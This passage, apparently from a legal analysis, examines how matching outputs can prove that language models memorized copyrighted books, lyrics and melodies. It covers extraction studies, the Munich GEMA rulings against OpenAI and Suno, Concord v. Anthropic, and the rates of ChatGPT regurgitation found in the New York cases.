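Adding up the probabilities of every near match is impossible, since changing one or two of 50 tokens allows more than a trillion variants. The researchers instead have the software build continuations one token at a time, keeping only about 20 of the most probable at each step. They then add the probabilities of the finished versions that are close enough to the original. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the probability of a near match, and it takes about as much computation as 20 draws. A reliable estimate from repeated draws can take about 100,000.

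Counting near-verbatim matches raised the share of Wikipedia passages that were extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages that the model would never produce exactly had a more than 85% chance of appearing in near-verbatim form. These matches should matter in court, because copyright infringement doesn't require an identical copy. But a looser definition also lets in more coincidences, so an expert has to apply the same definition to the text the model wasn't trained on.

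### Commercial systems

The models in those experiments have public weights, but most lawsuits concern commercial products that don't reveal token probabilities and have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They counted only long, continuous stretches of near-verbatim text.

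Ahmed and colleagues recovered some copyrighted text from all four models. One model yielded nearly all of two in-copyright books, while another yielded no more than part of a first chapter. Most experiments on the eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less of the book. The settings differed between models, so they do not rank the companies or estimate how much the models memorize overall.

A claimant can cite the study to show that safeguards do not rule out a long match. Without token probabilities, nobody can calculate the exact probability of a match, so her evidence depends on how much text matches. A near-verbatim chapter is still strong evidence. She should also save her outputs early, because models can become unavailable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product by the end of November 2025.

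Cooper is an author of all four of these extraction studies, so confirmation by a separate group would make them more persuasive in court.

### What a match leaves open

A match shows that the text was somewhere in the training data, but not which copy the model learned it from. The 200-book study also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced text from four small parts of the book, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, both of which Coates quotes and the model presumably learned elsewhere. Similarly, the seven largest models in the study all reproduced the same parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous lines that many websites repeat.

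An output that reproduces a few well-known sentences from a book is poor evidence that the developer had a copy. A model can learn many separate passages of a novel from reviews, study guides and fan pages, even if its training data didn't include the full text. That explanation becomes less plausible as the matches extend to passages that people rarely quote.

Small differences in the output can hint at its source. The Books3 copy of *Harry Potter* has British spelling, but Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B generated the book with American spelling. This suggests that the model had also trained on an American edition, although it might have changed the spelling itself.

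If a chatbot reproduces a novel, the output doesn't show where the developer got the file. Which copy the developer used often doesn't matter, but it is very important in a claim over pirated downloads like the one in *Bartz*.

The absence of a match proves much less than a match does. A company that reports a failed extraction has shown only that one method failed. For example, Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorized about 12.5% of *Beloved* when tested with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

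### Style, plot and characters

Many claimants have only an output that loosely resembles their work. Such an output may prove little, as Lemley and Cooper's test of Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* shows. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few sentences of the novel. It continued with a first-person story in a similar hard-boiled voice and named the narrator James Stark, also known as Sandman Slim. The prompt contained neither name, so the model had clearly learned something about the book, but none of the text it generated was a near-verbatim copy of Kadrey's.

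Meta did train on the novel, but the names alone would not prove it, because a model could learn them from a review or an encyclopedia article. The voice is even weaker evidence, since many crime novels share it. A plot summary would not prove it either if other people have published summaries of the book, because the model could have learned the plot from those.

Loose resemblance is also harder to measure. An expert can calculate the probability of 50 particular tokens, but to calculate the probability of "a similar story" she must first define what counts as similar. If she writes that definition after seeing the output, she can make almost any resemblance look unlikely. Even a resemblance that helps prove copying in fact may involve no protected expression.

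### Is a memorized work a "copy" in the weights?

If an output proves that a model has memorized a work, the copyright owner may argue that the model itself is an infringing copy, whether or not any user sees the text. Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a physical object that holds a work in fixed form, whatever the technology, as long as people can perceive or reproduce the work from it, with a machine if necessary.

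Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work fits this definition. Memorization happens during training, and a matching output is only a symptom of it. They reject the comparison with a video recorder, which copies whatever its owner chooses. A model's training makes it better at producing some outputs than others. In their view, the prompt affects whether the model outputs the text, but the text was already in the model.

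*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) takes the opposite position. As Lemley and Cooper describe its argument, nobody can read a work directly from the weights, and extraction depends too much on prompts and prior knowledge to show that the weights contain it. The paper draws an analogy with brain scans, which software can turn into a picture of what a person was looking at, but only by interpreting the signals.

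Lemley and Cooper answer that the model under test generates the text in an extraction, with no second system to reconstruct it. Comparisons with text the model was not trained on support them, since a prompt that supplied the content would work on that text too. The opposing paper also suggests that models mostly memorize generic or weakly protected material. That fits the licenses and boilerplate in *Train Once, Answer All*, but not the novels in the 200-book study.

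Lemley and Cooper nevertheless do not treat every memorized work as a legal copy, a narrower position than the one Cooper took with Grimmelmann. They predict that US courts will apply a functional test, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*.

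The difficult cases are works that a model outputs only once in hundreds or thousands of tries. Lemley and Cooper compare them to a video game that generates a new planet whenever a player arrives. The game's code can produce the planet without storing it beforehand. If a prompt produces a memorized passage once and other texts 999 times, nobody would say the model stores those other texts, so it is hard to say it stores the passage. They admit the analogy is imperfect, because the memorized passage may be far more probable than any of the other 999 texts.

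Under Lemley and Cooper's test, whether extraction is easy depends on the method as well as the model. A passage with a probability of only 0.1% may still be the most probable continuation, and software that searches for the most probable continuation will then produce it every time. This is awkward, because a better method could turn a lawful model into an infringing copy without changing its weights. They accept that the answer may change as research advances.

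Companies that publish their weights face the most risk, because every download would make another copy of the memorized works. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times in May 2025. Courts can also order infringing copies destroyed. A developer could still argue fair use, or that text nobody can practically extract is too trivial to count. Lemley and Cooper would prefer liability to depend only on whether a model's outputs infringe, but they think this would require extending current law.

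## When have courts accepted matching outputs as proof, and does the user's prompt matter?

The Munich Regional Court has twice relied on matching outputs to find that a model had memorized songs. GEMA, which licenses music for German songwriters and publishers, brought both cases. It sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs and Suno, an American AI music company, over the tunes of six. Suno argued that GEMA's prompts had caused the matches. Anthropic makes a similar argument in California, where music publishers are suing it over song lyrics.

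### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) decided *GEMA v. OpenAI* on November 11, 2025. Its published judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), covers nine German lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT short questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were, and then asked for the chorus and the first two verses. ChatGPT answered with the lyrics, altered in places.

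The court inferred memorization by ruling out the other explanations. Neither side disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. The prompts named each song but quoted none of its lyrics, so they did not supply the words. ChatGPT also ran no online search that could have retrieved them, and the lawyers had turned search off in the custom versions they used. The court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*. Comparing the lyrics with the outputs was enough to convince the judges under Germany's demanding standard of proof.

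GEMA's lawyers used both ordinary ChatGPT and custom versions of it, and the outputs from the custom versions seem the most open to attack. The lawyers had given those versions instructions saying that the chatbot was an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. Such instructions make a model more likely to recite lyrics, but a model that had not retained "Männer" could only have invented words for it.

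The Munich judges already knew that OpenAI had trained on the songs, so they only had to infer that the model had memorized them. If Songmill's maker denies using "Tin Boats", Whelan has to infer both training and memorization from a single clip, so the Munich judgment helps her less than it first appears to.

The court held that a memorized lyric is a reproduction under German law, even though it is spread across many parameters and nobody can point to a separate record of it. It ordered OpenAI to stop, disclose the extent of its use and its revenue, and pay damages. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court in June 2026, and no appeal ruling appears to have followed.

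### Melodies in Suno

The same judges decided *GEMA v. Suno* on July 31, 2026. The case concerned "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, GEMA claimed only the music this time, not the lyrics or recordings. Again, nobody disputed the training. Suno had copied millions of complete recordings from YouTube, including these six, by bypassing the site's download protection.

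The judgment, LG München I (2026), describes how GEMA produced its evidence. Its staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's original lyrics, its title and a style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered the same prompt between 4 and 176 times per song, 338 times in all, and submitted the output that showed the infringement most strikingly.

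The court first held that a model memorizes a song if its parameters retain at least part of the song's content, not only general patterns. In the OpenAI case, it had described the model as absorbing the lyrics completely. Here it did not require an exact copy, because audio models discard detail by design.

The judges then played all the songs and outputs aloud at a hearing in March 2026 and compared them note by note. They refused to appoint an expert for this because the legal test is what an average listener would recognize. For "Atemlos durch die Nacht", they found that the output had taken both the melody and the way the song builds.

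Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the matches were too long and complex to be explained by chance. In the court's view, the prompts could not explain them either. Lyrics require stressed syllables to fall on stressed beats, but a composer could set the same words to entirely different music. Entering a prompt repeatedly does not steer the model, because the input, the parameters and the resulting probabilities stay the same. Having ruled out chance and steering, the court accepted one matching output per song as proof.

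Suno argued that a model's contents can't be inferred from its outputs, and that its weights were too small to hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA had claimed only that the model held six songs, and that models tend to retain what appears often in their training data. Suno also asked for an expert opinion on memorization. The court refused because Suno had not engaged with the studies GEMA submitted or offered a plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. Suno's own expert report contained no facts to support an alternative explanation.

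### What does one match in 176 tries show?

The court was right that repeated prompting does not steer a model. But GEMA also picked the most striking result, and choosing from many outputs makes a coincidental match more likely. Suno returns two recordings for each prompt, so GEMA could choose from up to 352 recordings of "Atemlos".

The table shows how much this could matter if a model that had not memorized a song produced a similar enough melody once in 1,000 recordings. That rate is only an illustration.

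| Song | Identical prompts | Recordings | Chance of at least one accidental match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 | 30% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 | 22% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 | 2.8% |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 | 2.4% |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 | 1.6% |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 | 8 | 0.8% |

If the chance of an accidental match is one in a million, the figure for "Atemlos" falls to about 0.035%. The evidence on "Atemlos" and "Big in Japan" therefore depends mostly on the finding that the matches were long and complex. The evidence on "Mambo No. 5" depends on that finding much less.

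The figure of one in 176 also doesn't measure the true success rate, which could be anywhere from one recording in 352 to nearly all of them. GEMA alleged that its other prompts for the six songs had also produced infringing outputs, but it did not submit those outputs.

The court treated retention and ease of access as separate questions. It rejected GEMA's claim that Suno made the songs available to the public on demand, because the 176 prompts showed that users could not call up a song when they chose. It did not reject the claim that the model contained a copy on that ground, since it held that a copy does not have to play back reliably. A US judge who applied the ease-of-extraction test that Lemley and Cooper predict might disagree about the copy, since 176 prompts may be too many to count as easy extraction.

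### Do lyrics determine a melody?

The court's view of lyrics is correct but incomplete. The same words can have different tunes, as "O Little Town of Bethlehem" does in the United States and England. But besides the stresses, lyrics set the number of syllables in a line, the rhymes and often the division into verse and chorus. A style such as disco also narrows the likely tempo, chords and instruments. Two independent disco settings of the same words will therefore have more in common than two random songs, and only the resemblance beyond that is evidence of memorization.

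GEMA's repetitions could have helped to separate the effect of the model's memory from the constraint that the words of "Atemlos" placed on the tune. If the words determined the tune, nearly all 352 recordings would share it, so finding it in only a few would rule that explanation out. If most recordings shared it, the court would need another way to tell memory from constraint.

The best way to test whether the lyrics could have supplied the melodies would be a control like the test with Jalen Brunson's remark. An expert would give Suno the lyrics, title and style of songs released after its training ended, repeat each prompt 176 times, and check whether the real melodies ever appeared. If they never did, the lyrics could not have supplied them. The court did not require this control. Suno could have run it, since it had the model and knew what was in the training data.

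The judges' refusal to consult an expert looks more defensible for the same reason. An appeal court could still question it, because they decided a statistical point without independent technical advice. But Suno held nearly all the relevant evidence, so it should have been able to offer more than a denial.

The lyrics also worked as a cue. When Suno prepared its training data, it joined each recording to its title, genre and lyrics so that the model would learn which words go with which sounds. Entering the full lyrics of "Forever Young" is therefore close to the best possible way to get the model to reproduce its music. This does not undermine the finding of memorization, since a cue works only if the model has memorized the music. But it suggests that a user who types only a theme would get the tune far less often. GEMA, citing forum and social media posts, alleged that users regularly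 paste in existing lyrics.

### What followed from the finding

After finding memorization, the court held that the model contained copies of the six songs. It compared the model's weights to a JPEG, which scatters a picture's information through the file, and to an MP3, which keeps only the sound people can hear. European law lets developers copy works for automated analysis, but the court held that this exception does not cover songs a model has memorized. It added that if developers cannot prevent memorization, they cannot use the exception to train on protected works at all.

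The matching outputs also hurt Suno's fair use defense. A German rule for collecting societies allowed the Munich court to judge Suno's training in the United States, and the court applied US law. It distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because the training material in those cases never reappeared in outputs. Judge Alsup had written in *Bartz* that the authors "would have a different case" if users had seen infringing outputs. The Munich court left open whether the weights are copies under US law, and its reading of fair use does not bind American judges.

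The court prohibited the infringing acts for all six songs and found Suno liable for damages on the four for which GEMA had sought them. The judgment was not final when issued, and Suno could appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court. Conventus Law thought Suno would probably appeal and challenge, among other things, the 176 prompts. No appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. GEMA can enforce the injunction before the judgment becomes final if it posts security of €150,000 for each prohibited act.

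### Who made the copy, the user or the developer?

An infringing output also raises the question of who caused it, the user who asked for it or the company whose model generated it. In the OpenAI case, the Munich court held the company responsible because it controls the process. The court accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an output, but ruled that simple questions like GEMA's do not count as provocation.

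In *Suno* the court explained more fully the difference between open-ended prompts, which leave the result to the model, and steering prompts, which are evaluative or suggestive and push the model toward a particular result. The court considered GEMA's prompts open-ended, so in its view GEMA's staff had merely triggered outputs that Suno caused by training and running the model. The judges rejected a comparison with a recording device, which copies what its user selects. Conventus Law points out that this reasoning applies only if the model has memorized the work and the work comes out in response to open-ended prompts. If a song appeared only after steering, a claimant would have to show that Suno played a central role in the infringement and acted with intent. The court thought GEMA had shown both anyway.

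The prompts were "open-ended" only in the sense that they did not contain the material at issue, which was the melody of "Forever Young" in one case and the lyrics of "Männer" in the other. Someone who types in all the words of "Forever Young" with its title and period style presumably wants that song, and someone who asks for the words of "Männer" certainly wants those lyrics. Whether the prompt contained the material is the right question for deciding whether a model has memorized it. It is less obviously the right question for deciding who is responsible, because a user can choose a work without supplying any of it.

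### The US rule on direct infringement

Under US law, a direct infringer must have caused the copy through its own actions. Courts call this requirement volitional conduct, although the infringer does not have to know that the copying is unlawful. The Ninth Circuit has held that a company acts volitionally if it "exercised control" over the copying or "selected any material for upload, download, transmission, or storage".

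A shop that lets customers use its photocopier does not copy the books they bring in. If the shop had scanned the books itself and printed pages on request, it would be harder to say that only the customer was copying. Anthropic is more like the shop that scanned the books, since it chose the training data and the customer brings only a request. But Anthropic did not choose which song the customer would ask for, and its model may produce something else.

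A company that does not copy directly can still be liable for contributing to a user's infringement, or for profiting from infringement it could have stopped. The claimant then has to prove that a user infringed.

### *Concord v. Anthropic*

The music publishing groups Universal, Concord and ABKCO are suing Anthropic over the lyrics to 499 songs. They initially argued that Anthropic both copied the lyrics itself and was liable for copying by its users. In the spring of 2025 Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the claims based on users. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that it was not enough to allege that unidentified users might prompt Claude for lyrics. Loeb & Loeb reports that in October 2025 she let amended versions of those claims proceed, finding it plausible that Anthropic had knowingly allowed outputs containing lyrics and profited from them.

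The publishers then told Anthropic on April 19, 2026, that they did not intend to pursue those claims (Concord Music Group, 2026). Their case over Claude's outputs now depends on showing that Anthropic itself makes the copies.

The publishers' main brief, Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), relies on an investigation in which people working for them prompted Claude. The publishers say Claude produced verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics for all 499 songs when asked directly. They say it also produced their lyrics in response to dozens of indirect requests and requests for derivative works, and often named the song it was copying. Robert Leonard, a linguistics professor working for the publishers, compared the outputs with the lyrics and found substantially verbatim overlap.

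The publishers use these outputs differently from how GEMA used its own. They treat them as infringements in their own right and as evidence against fair use, and they draw the same distinction from *Bartz* and *Kadrey* that the Munich court later drew. They do not need a match to prove training, because Anthropic accepts that it trained Claude on the lyrics, and they are not asking the judge to find a copy in the weights.

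The publishers argue that Anthropic acted with volition because it chose the lyrics as training data, stored them and built the system that sends them to users. They say an automatic process is still the company's own act if the company designed it for that purpose and for its own profit. They add that blaming users would be unfair to those who received lyrics they never requested.

PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's argument that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in the case. Publishers cannot infringe their own copyrights, so if the prompter makes the copy, an output requested by their agent is not infringement.

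The publishers reply that a company is liable for copyrighted material it delivers to an owner's investigator. In one of the decisions they cite, a California court accepted an investigator's repeated access to films on a streaming device as sufficient evidence that the device's users had access too. That reasoning works well when any customer would have received the same thing, as with a plain request for a famous song's lyrics, but less well when only an investigator would write the prompt. The same problem weakened Getty's evidence in London.

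In August the publishers added the argument that Anthropic's guardrails show it controls Claude's output and so acts with volition, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). The argument has some support in the Ninth Circuit's reference to control. But the ability to stop someone else's copying is normally a basis for vicarious liability, one of the claims the publishers dropped. It would also be odd if trying to prevent infringement made a company more clearly the infringer. In reply, Anthropic cites expert analysis that its current guardrails are "extremely effective" and says it collected lyrics only as a byproduct of gathering public text, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026).

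Judge Lee heard the motions at an all-day hearing on October 21, 2026. She suggested that Claude's "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and asked how to divide up the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a second hearing on October 30, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. The categories matter because a verbatim lyric, a garbled one and a new song in a similar style raise different questions about copying, and the user's part in each may differ. She does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

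In January 2026 the same publishers filed a second suit against Anthropic, which also names two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. The case, also before Judge Lee, covers more than 20,000 songs. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026), the publishers allege that the defendants used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download pirated books of lyrics and sheet music. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on November 4 the judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint.

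That dismissal does not decide anything about the 499 songs, and it may not have ended all of the second suit. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) shows that Anthropic moved to dismiss only the claims over outputs and missing copyright notices, while Amodei moved to dismiss the BitTorrent claim against himself. Neither motion challenged the BitTorrent claim against the company.

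### What the prompt changes

US law has no settled equivalent of the Munich court's distinction between open-ended and steering prompts, but the arguments in *Concord* suggest how US courts might apply it. The table separates what a match proves about the model from who is likely to be responsible for the copy. The last column is a prediction based on the arguments so far, except where it refers to a ruling.

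| What the user enters | Does a match show memorization? | Who made the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| A theme, such as leaving a fishing town | Yes, if the match is long and distinctive | The developer has little basis for blaming the user |
| A request for a named song's words | Yes | The developer, in Munich; disputed in *Concord* |
| A song's full lyrics, title and style | For the melody, but not for the words | The developer, in Munich; undecided in the US |
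| The opening lines, with a request to continue | Yes, if the continuation is long and hard to guess | Either side could argue that the other did |
| The whole text or a recording, with a request to copy it | No | Probably the user |

Whether a model memorized a work and who copied it are separate questions, most clearly when a user asks for a named song's lyrics. The title contains almost none of the lyrics, so a matching output is good evidence of memorization. But the user chose the song, which gives Anthropic its best argument that the user did the copying. Investigators tend to write prompts of this kind because they produce matches quickly.

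The publishers therefore have a stronger case over lyrics that Claude produced for people who had not asked for them, because those users did not select the song. Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale* reports that the publishers also cite Anthropic's records, which they say show Claude reproducing lyrics for users in response to a wide range of prompts. If the publishers are right about those records, they can also use them to answer the objection that their own agents produced the evidence.

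## How often do models reproduce works in ordinary use?

Tests run for a lawsuit can show what a model is able to produce, but claimants need output logs, the stored records of users' conversations with the model, to show what users receive. A log contains the user's prompt as well as the answer, so an expert can also check whether the user pasted in the text that the model repeated.

Experts for both sides in the New York cases against OpenAI ran unusually large searches of ChatGPT conversations for the claimants' articles and books, and all found very few copies. The parties disagree about whether the conversations were a fair sample and whether rare copying matters.

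### Getting the logs

According to News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers first requested logs in May and June 2024 and later asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and offered instead to search for runs of words from the publishers' articles and produce only the relevant conversations.

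In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in the sample, with identifying details removed. In a letter asking her to reconsider, OpenAI (2025) argued that this would expose the private conversations of millions of people for little relevant evidence. The publishers' expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, would contain relevant outputs. OpenAI added that the publishers had recently said it was too burdensome to produce 82,150 logs of their own side's use.

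Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He rejected the privacy objection and found no error in Judge Wang's refusal to let OpenAI select the conversations by search. If OpenAI had done so, the publishers could not have measured what its search missed.

By then, OpenAI had delivered a first version of the conversations, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called it "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived on January 22, a week before fact discovery closed.

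The publishers also wanted two collections of conversations that OpenAI's staff had gathered for Project Giraffe, its internal work on regurgitation. OpenAI opposed the request, calling such collections unrepresentative and incomplete. Bloomberg Law reported that on March 9, 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it began using a filter to block regurgitated text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as recently discovered. In May, OpenAI told the publishers that they had been able to inspect the larger collection, with 78 million conversations, since April 2025.

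OpenAI (2026) explains in its brief against the book authors that it could not compare every output with trillions of words of training data. Instead, it ran tests to find the passages its models were most likely to regurgitate and put them into a compact index, called a Bloom filter, that screens each output as the model generates it. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Logs from after these changes show how the finished product behaves, while earlier logs come closer to showing what the model would do without the filter.

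### What the experts found

OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that its expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, or 1.2 per million conversations. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts ran their own searches and found 1.1 per million for the *Times* and the Daily News papers, 0.2 for Ziff Davis, 0.08 for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.02 for the Intercept.

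After the later production, the experts had 108 million conversations. According to PPC Land, the opening reports from all sides alleged 68 regurgitations of news articles in that set. In the authors' case, OpenAI's expert found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim instances in the 20 million conversations, and the authors found 31 in the 108 million. The intervals in the table account only for sampling error.

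| Works | Who counted | Conversations | Instances | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 24 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| News articles | Experts for all sides | 108 million | 68 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Books | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 14 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Books | The authors | 108 million | 31 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The rates are lower for the larger set of 108 million conversations, even though most of those conversations predate the filter. The experts may have used different definitions of a match, and the publishers say the older conversations include none in which ChatGPT retrieved text from the web. Comparing these totals therefore does not measure how much the filter reduced copying.

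A rate of 1.2 copies per million conversations is negligible for any one user, but ChatGPT has many users. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies, with an interval of roughly 800 to 1,800. The publishers say OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations for storage. Ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copies at the same rate.

The rate also depends on which conversations are counted, since most people who use ChatGPT aren't asking about the news. In their dispute over the logs, the publishers cited research that classed between 14% and 24% of ChatGPT conversations as seeking information. If only those count, the 24 instances come to between 5 and 9 per million. If only one conversation in a thousand concerned the publishers' articles, the rate among those conversations would be about 1 in 830. OpenAI's figure measures how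 often ChatGPT copies these works across all conversations, not how often someone who wants an article gets its text.

A random sample may contain no copies of a small claimant's work. At the Intercept's rate of 0.02 per million, a sample of 20 million would contain none about two times in three. Whelan, with one song, would do better to ask Songmill's maker to search all its logs for her chorus than to ask for a random sample, which is more useful for estimating a rate.

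### What counts as a match

The 24 instances are far fewer than the 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations that the publishers' expert had predicted. Part of the gap may come from how the prediction was defined. In its letter, OpenAI said the prediction covered outputs with relevant information. Ten days later, in an objection to the same order, OpenAI (2025) described it as the share of conversations that might support the claim that ChatGPT recites articles verbatim. A close paraphrase could be relevant to the case without being verbatim.

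Even for verbatim text, the count depends on how many consecutive words an expert requires. OpenAI reports two maximum lengths, 29 and 43 words, for the news passages that experts found in the logs. A 16-word minimum would include both passages, a 30-word minimum would include one, and a 50-word minimum would exclude every news instance. In the authors' case, 12 of the 14 passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. A 50-word minimum would reduce the count from 14 to 2, and the rate from 0.7 to 0.1 per million.

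A low minimum, by contrast, picks up shared quotations and agency copy. An expert can reduce this problem by removing quoted material before the comparison and checking each remaining match against the user's prompt.

Another way to define a match is by the share of a work that appears in the copy. The *Times* and the Daily News papers use this method to identify the works they can already prove OpenAI and Microsoft copied into their datasets. PPC Land reports that they count an article only if at least 80% of its three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. Ziff Davis instead relies mainly on the share of an article's words that appear in the copy.

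Those thresholds suit a search for whole articles in a dataset, but they would miss nearly all the copying in the logs. An 800-word article has 798 three-word sequences, and a 43-word passage copied from it contains 41 of them, or about 5%. An expert who applied the 80% rule to chatbot answers would report no copying, although the 16-word rule alone would flag the passage. Two experts' rates are therefore comparable only if they counted the same thing.

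### Tests with prompts written for the case

OpenAI's expert also prompted the models himself. In one study, he submitted prompts about 710 of the publishers' works, chosen at random, and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. With no instances in 68,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 44 per million (1 in 23,000) at the usual 95% confidence level, which is far above the rate in the logs.

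The trials were not independent either, because the expert generated nearly 100 outputs for each work, and models memorize some works much more than others. Counted by work, the result is zero out of 710. That is compatible with such prompts being able to elicit regurgitation of up to 0.4% of the works, or about 45,000 of the 10.8 million in the case. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT doesn't readily recite a typical article from the archive, but the test could easily have missed the few articles that ChatGPT does recite.

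In the other study, the expert used adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model output memorized text. He took 19 articles, one from each outlet, and submitted more than 9,400 prompts. On average, the models regurgitated 2.3% of an article. A sample this small could easily have missed heavily memorized articles. If a model had heavily memorized 1% of the articles, a random sample of 19 would include none of them about 83% of the time.

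OpenAI says experts for the *Times*, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, along with unreleased models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have. It says they obtained part of the text of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works.

OpenAI presents these figures as very low. In an 800-word article, 4.4% is indeed very little, about 35 words. But 2.6% of the *Times*'s six million articles would be about 157,000 articles. An average also doesn't show whether a few passages are much longer than the rest.

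The authors' expert submitted more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which gave the model a passage from a book and told it to continue word for word. The longest continuous passage he got back was 1,899 words of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. That is several pages of text, much too long to be a coincidence, though OpenAI points out that it is only 0.62% of the novel.

That result distinguishes the case from *Kadrey v. Meta*, on which OpenAI relies. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert used adversarial prompts and could not get a Llama model to produce more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books. The judge concluded that Llama could not give users a meaningful portion of those books. OpenAI cannot make the same claim about its models' capabilities, because the passage from *A Game of Thrones* is about 38 times as long as the *Kadrey* maximum, and two of the passages real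 ChatGPT users received also exceeded it.

OpenAI instead argues that users almost never receive such text, and that the authors' expert needed millions of prompts to find his longest example. The *Kadrey* court did not have to decide whether that is enough, because the model there produced so little of the books even when testers tried to make it reproduce them. The *Kadrey* result also applies only to the books in that suit, which did not include the heavily memorized first *Harry Potter* book.

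### Did OpenAI's deletions skew the sample?

The publishers argue that the rate in the 20 million conversations is low partly because OpenAI deleted other conversations. They say that after the *Times* sued in December 2023, OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted or marked as temporary, and nearly all logs from the service through which other companies use its models. On May 13, 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers say OpenAI considered how to comply, decided that it would be difficult, and kept deleting logs.

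Some of the conversations selected for the sample disappeared as a result. The publishers say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the sample, including more than a million conversations because of deletions and another 731,402 because of a "processing error".

Replacing 10% of a sample would not change the result much unless the missing conversations were very different from the rest. If they had contained copies at ten times the observed rate, the experts would have found about 46 instances instead of 24. Reaching 200, the low end of the publishers' prediction, would have required about 75 times the observed rate in the missing conversations.

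The earlier deletions are harder to assess because they removed conversations before anyone drew the sample. Someone who uses ChatGPT to read a paywalled article may be more likely than other users to choose a temporary chat or delete the conversation afterward. If so, the surviving logs understate the copying. A larger sample of those logs would not correct this error, and the statistical intervals don't account for it.

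Redaction can also lower the count. The publishers complain that even the second version of the logs masked many names and web addresses, including their own. News articles contain many names, and masking one in the middle of a 29-word passage leaves two runs of 14 words, which a search for 16 consecutive words will miss.

The publishers' strongest argument is that the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched their articles from the web. They say the 88 million older logs contain no such conversations, so the sample is their main evidence of how often retrieval leads to copying. Their argument is weaker for text that a model memorized, because the older logs were not part of the disputed sampling and adding them did not raise the rate. But OpenAI assembled both collections for its own purposes, so neither is a random sample of everything users received.

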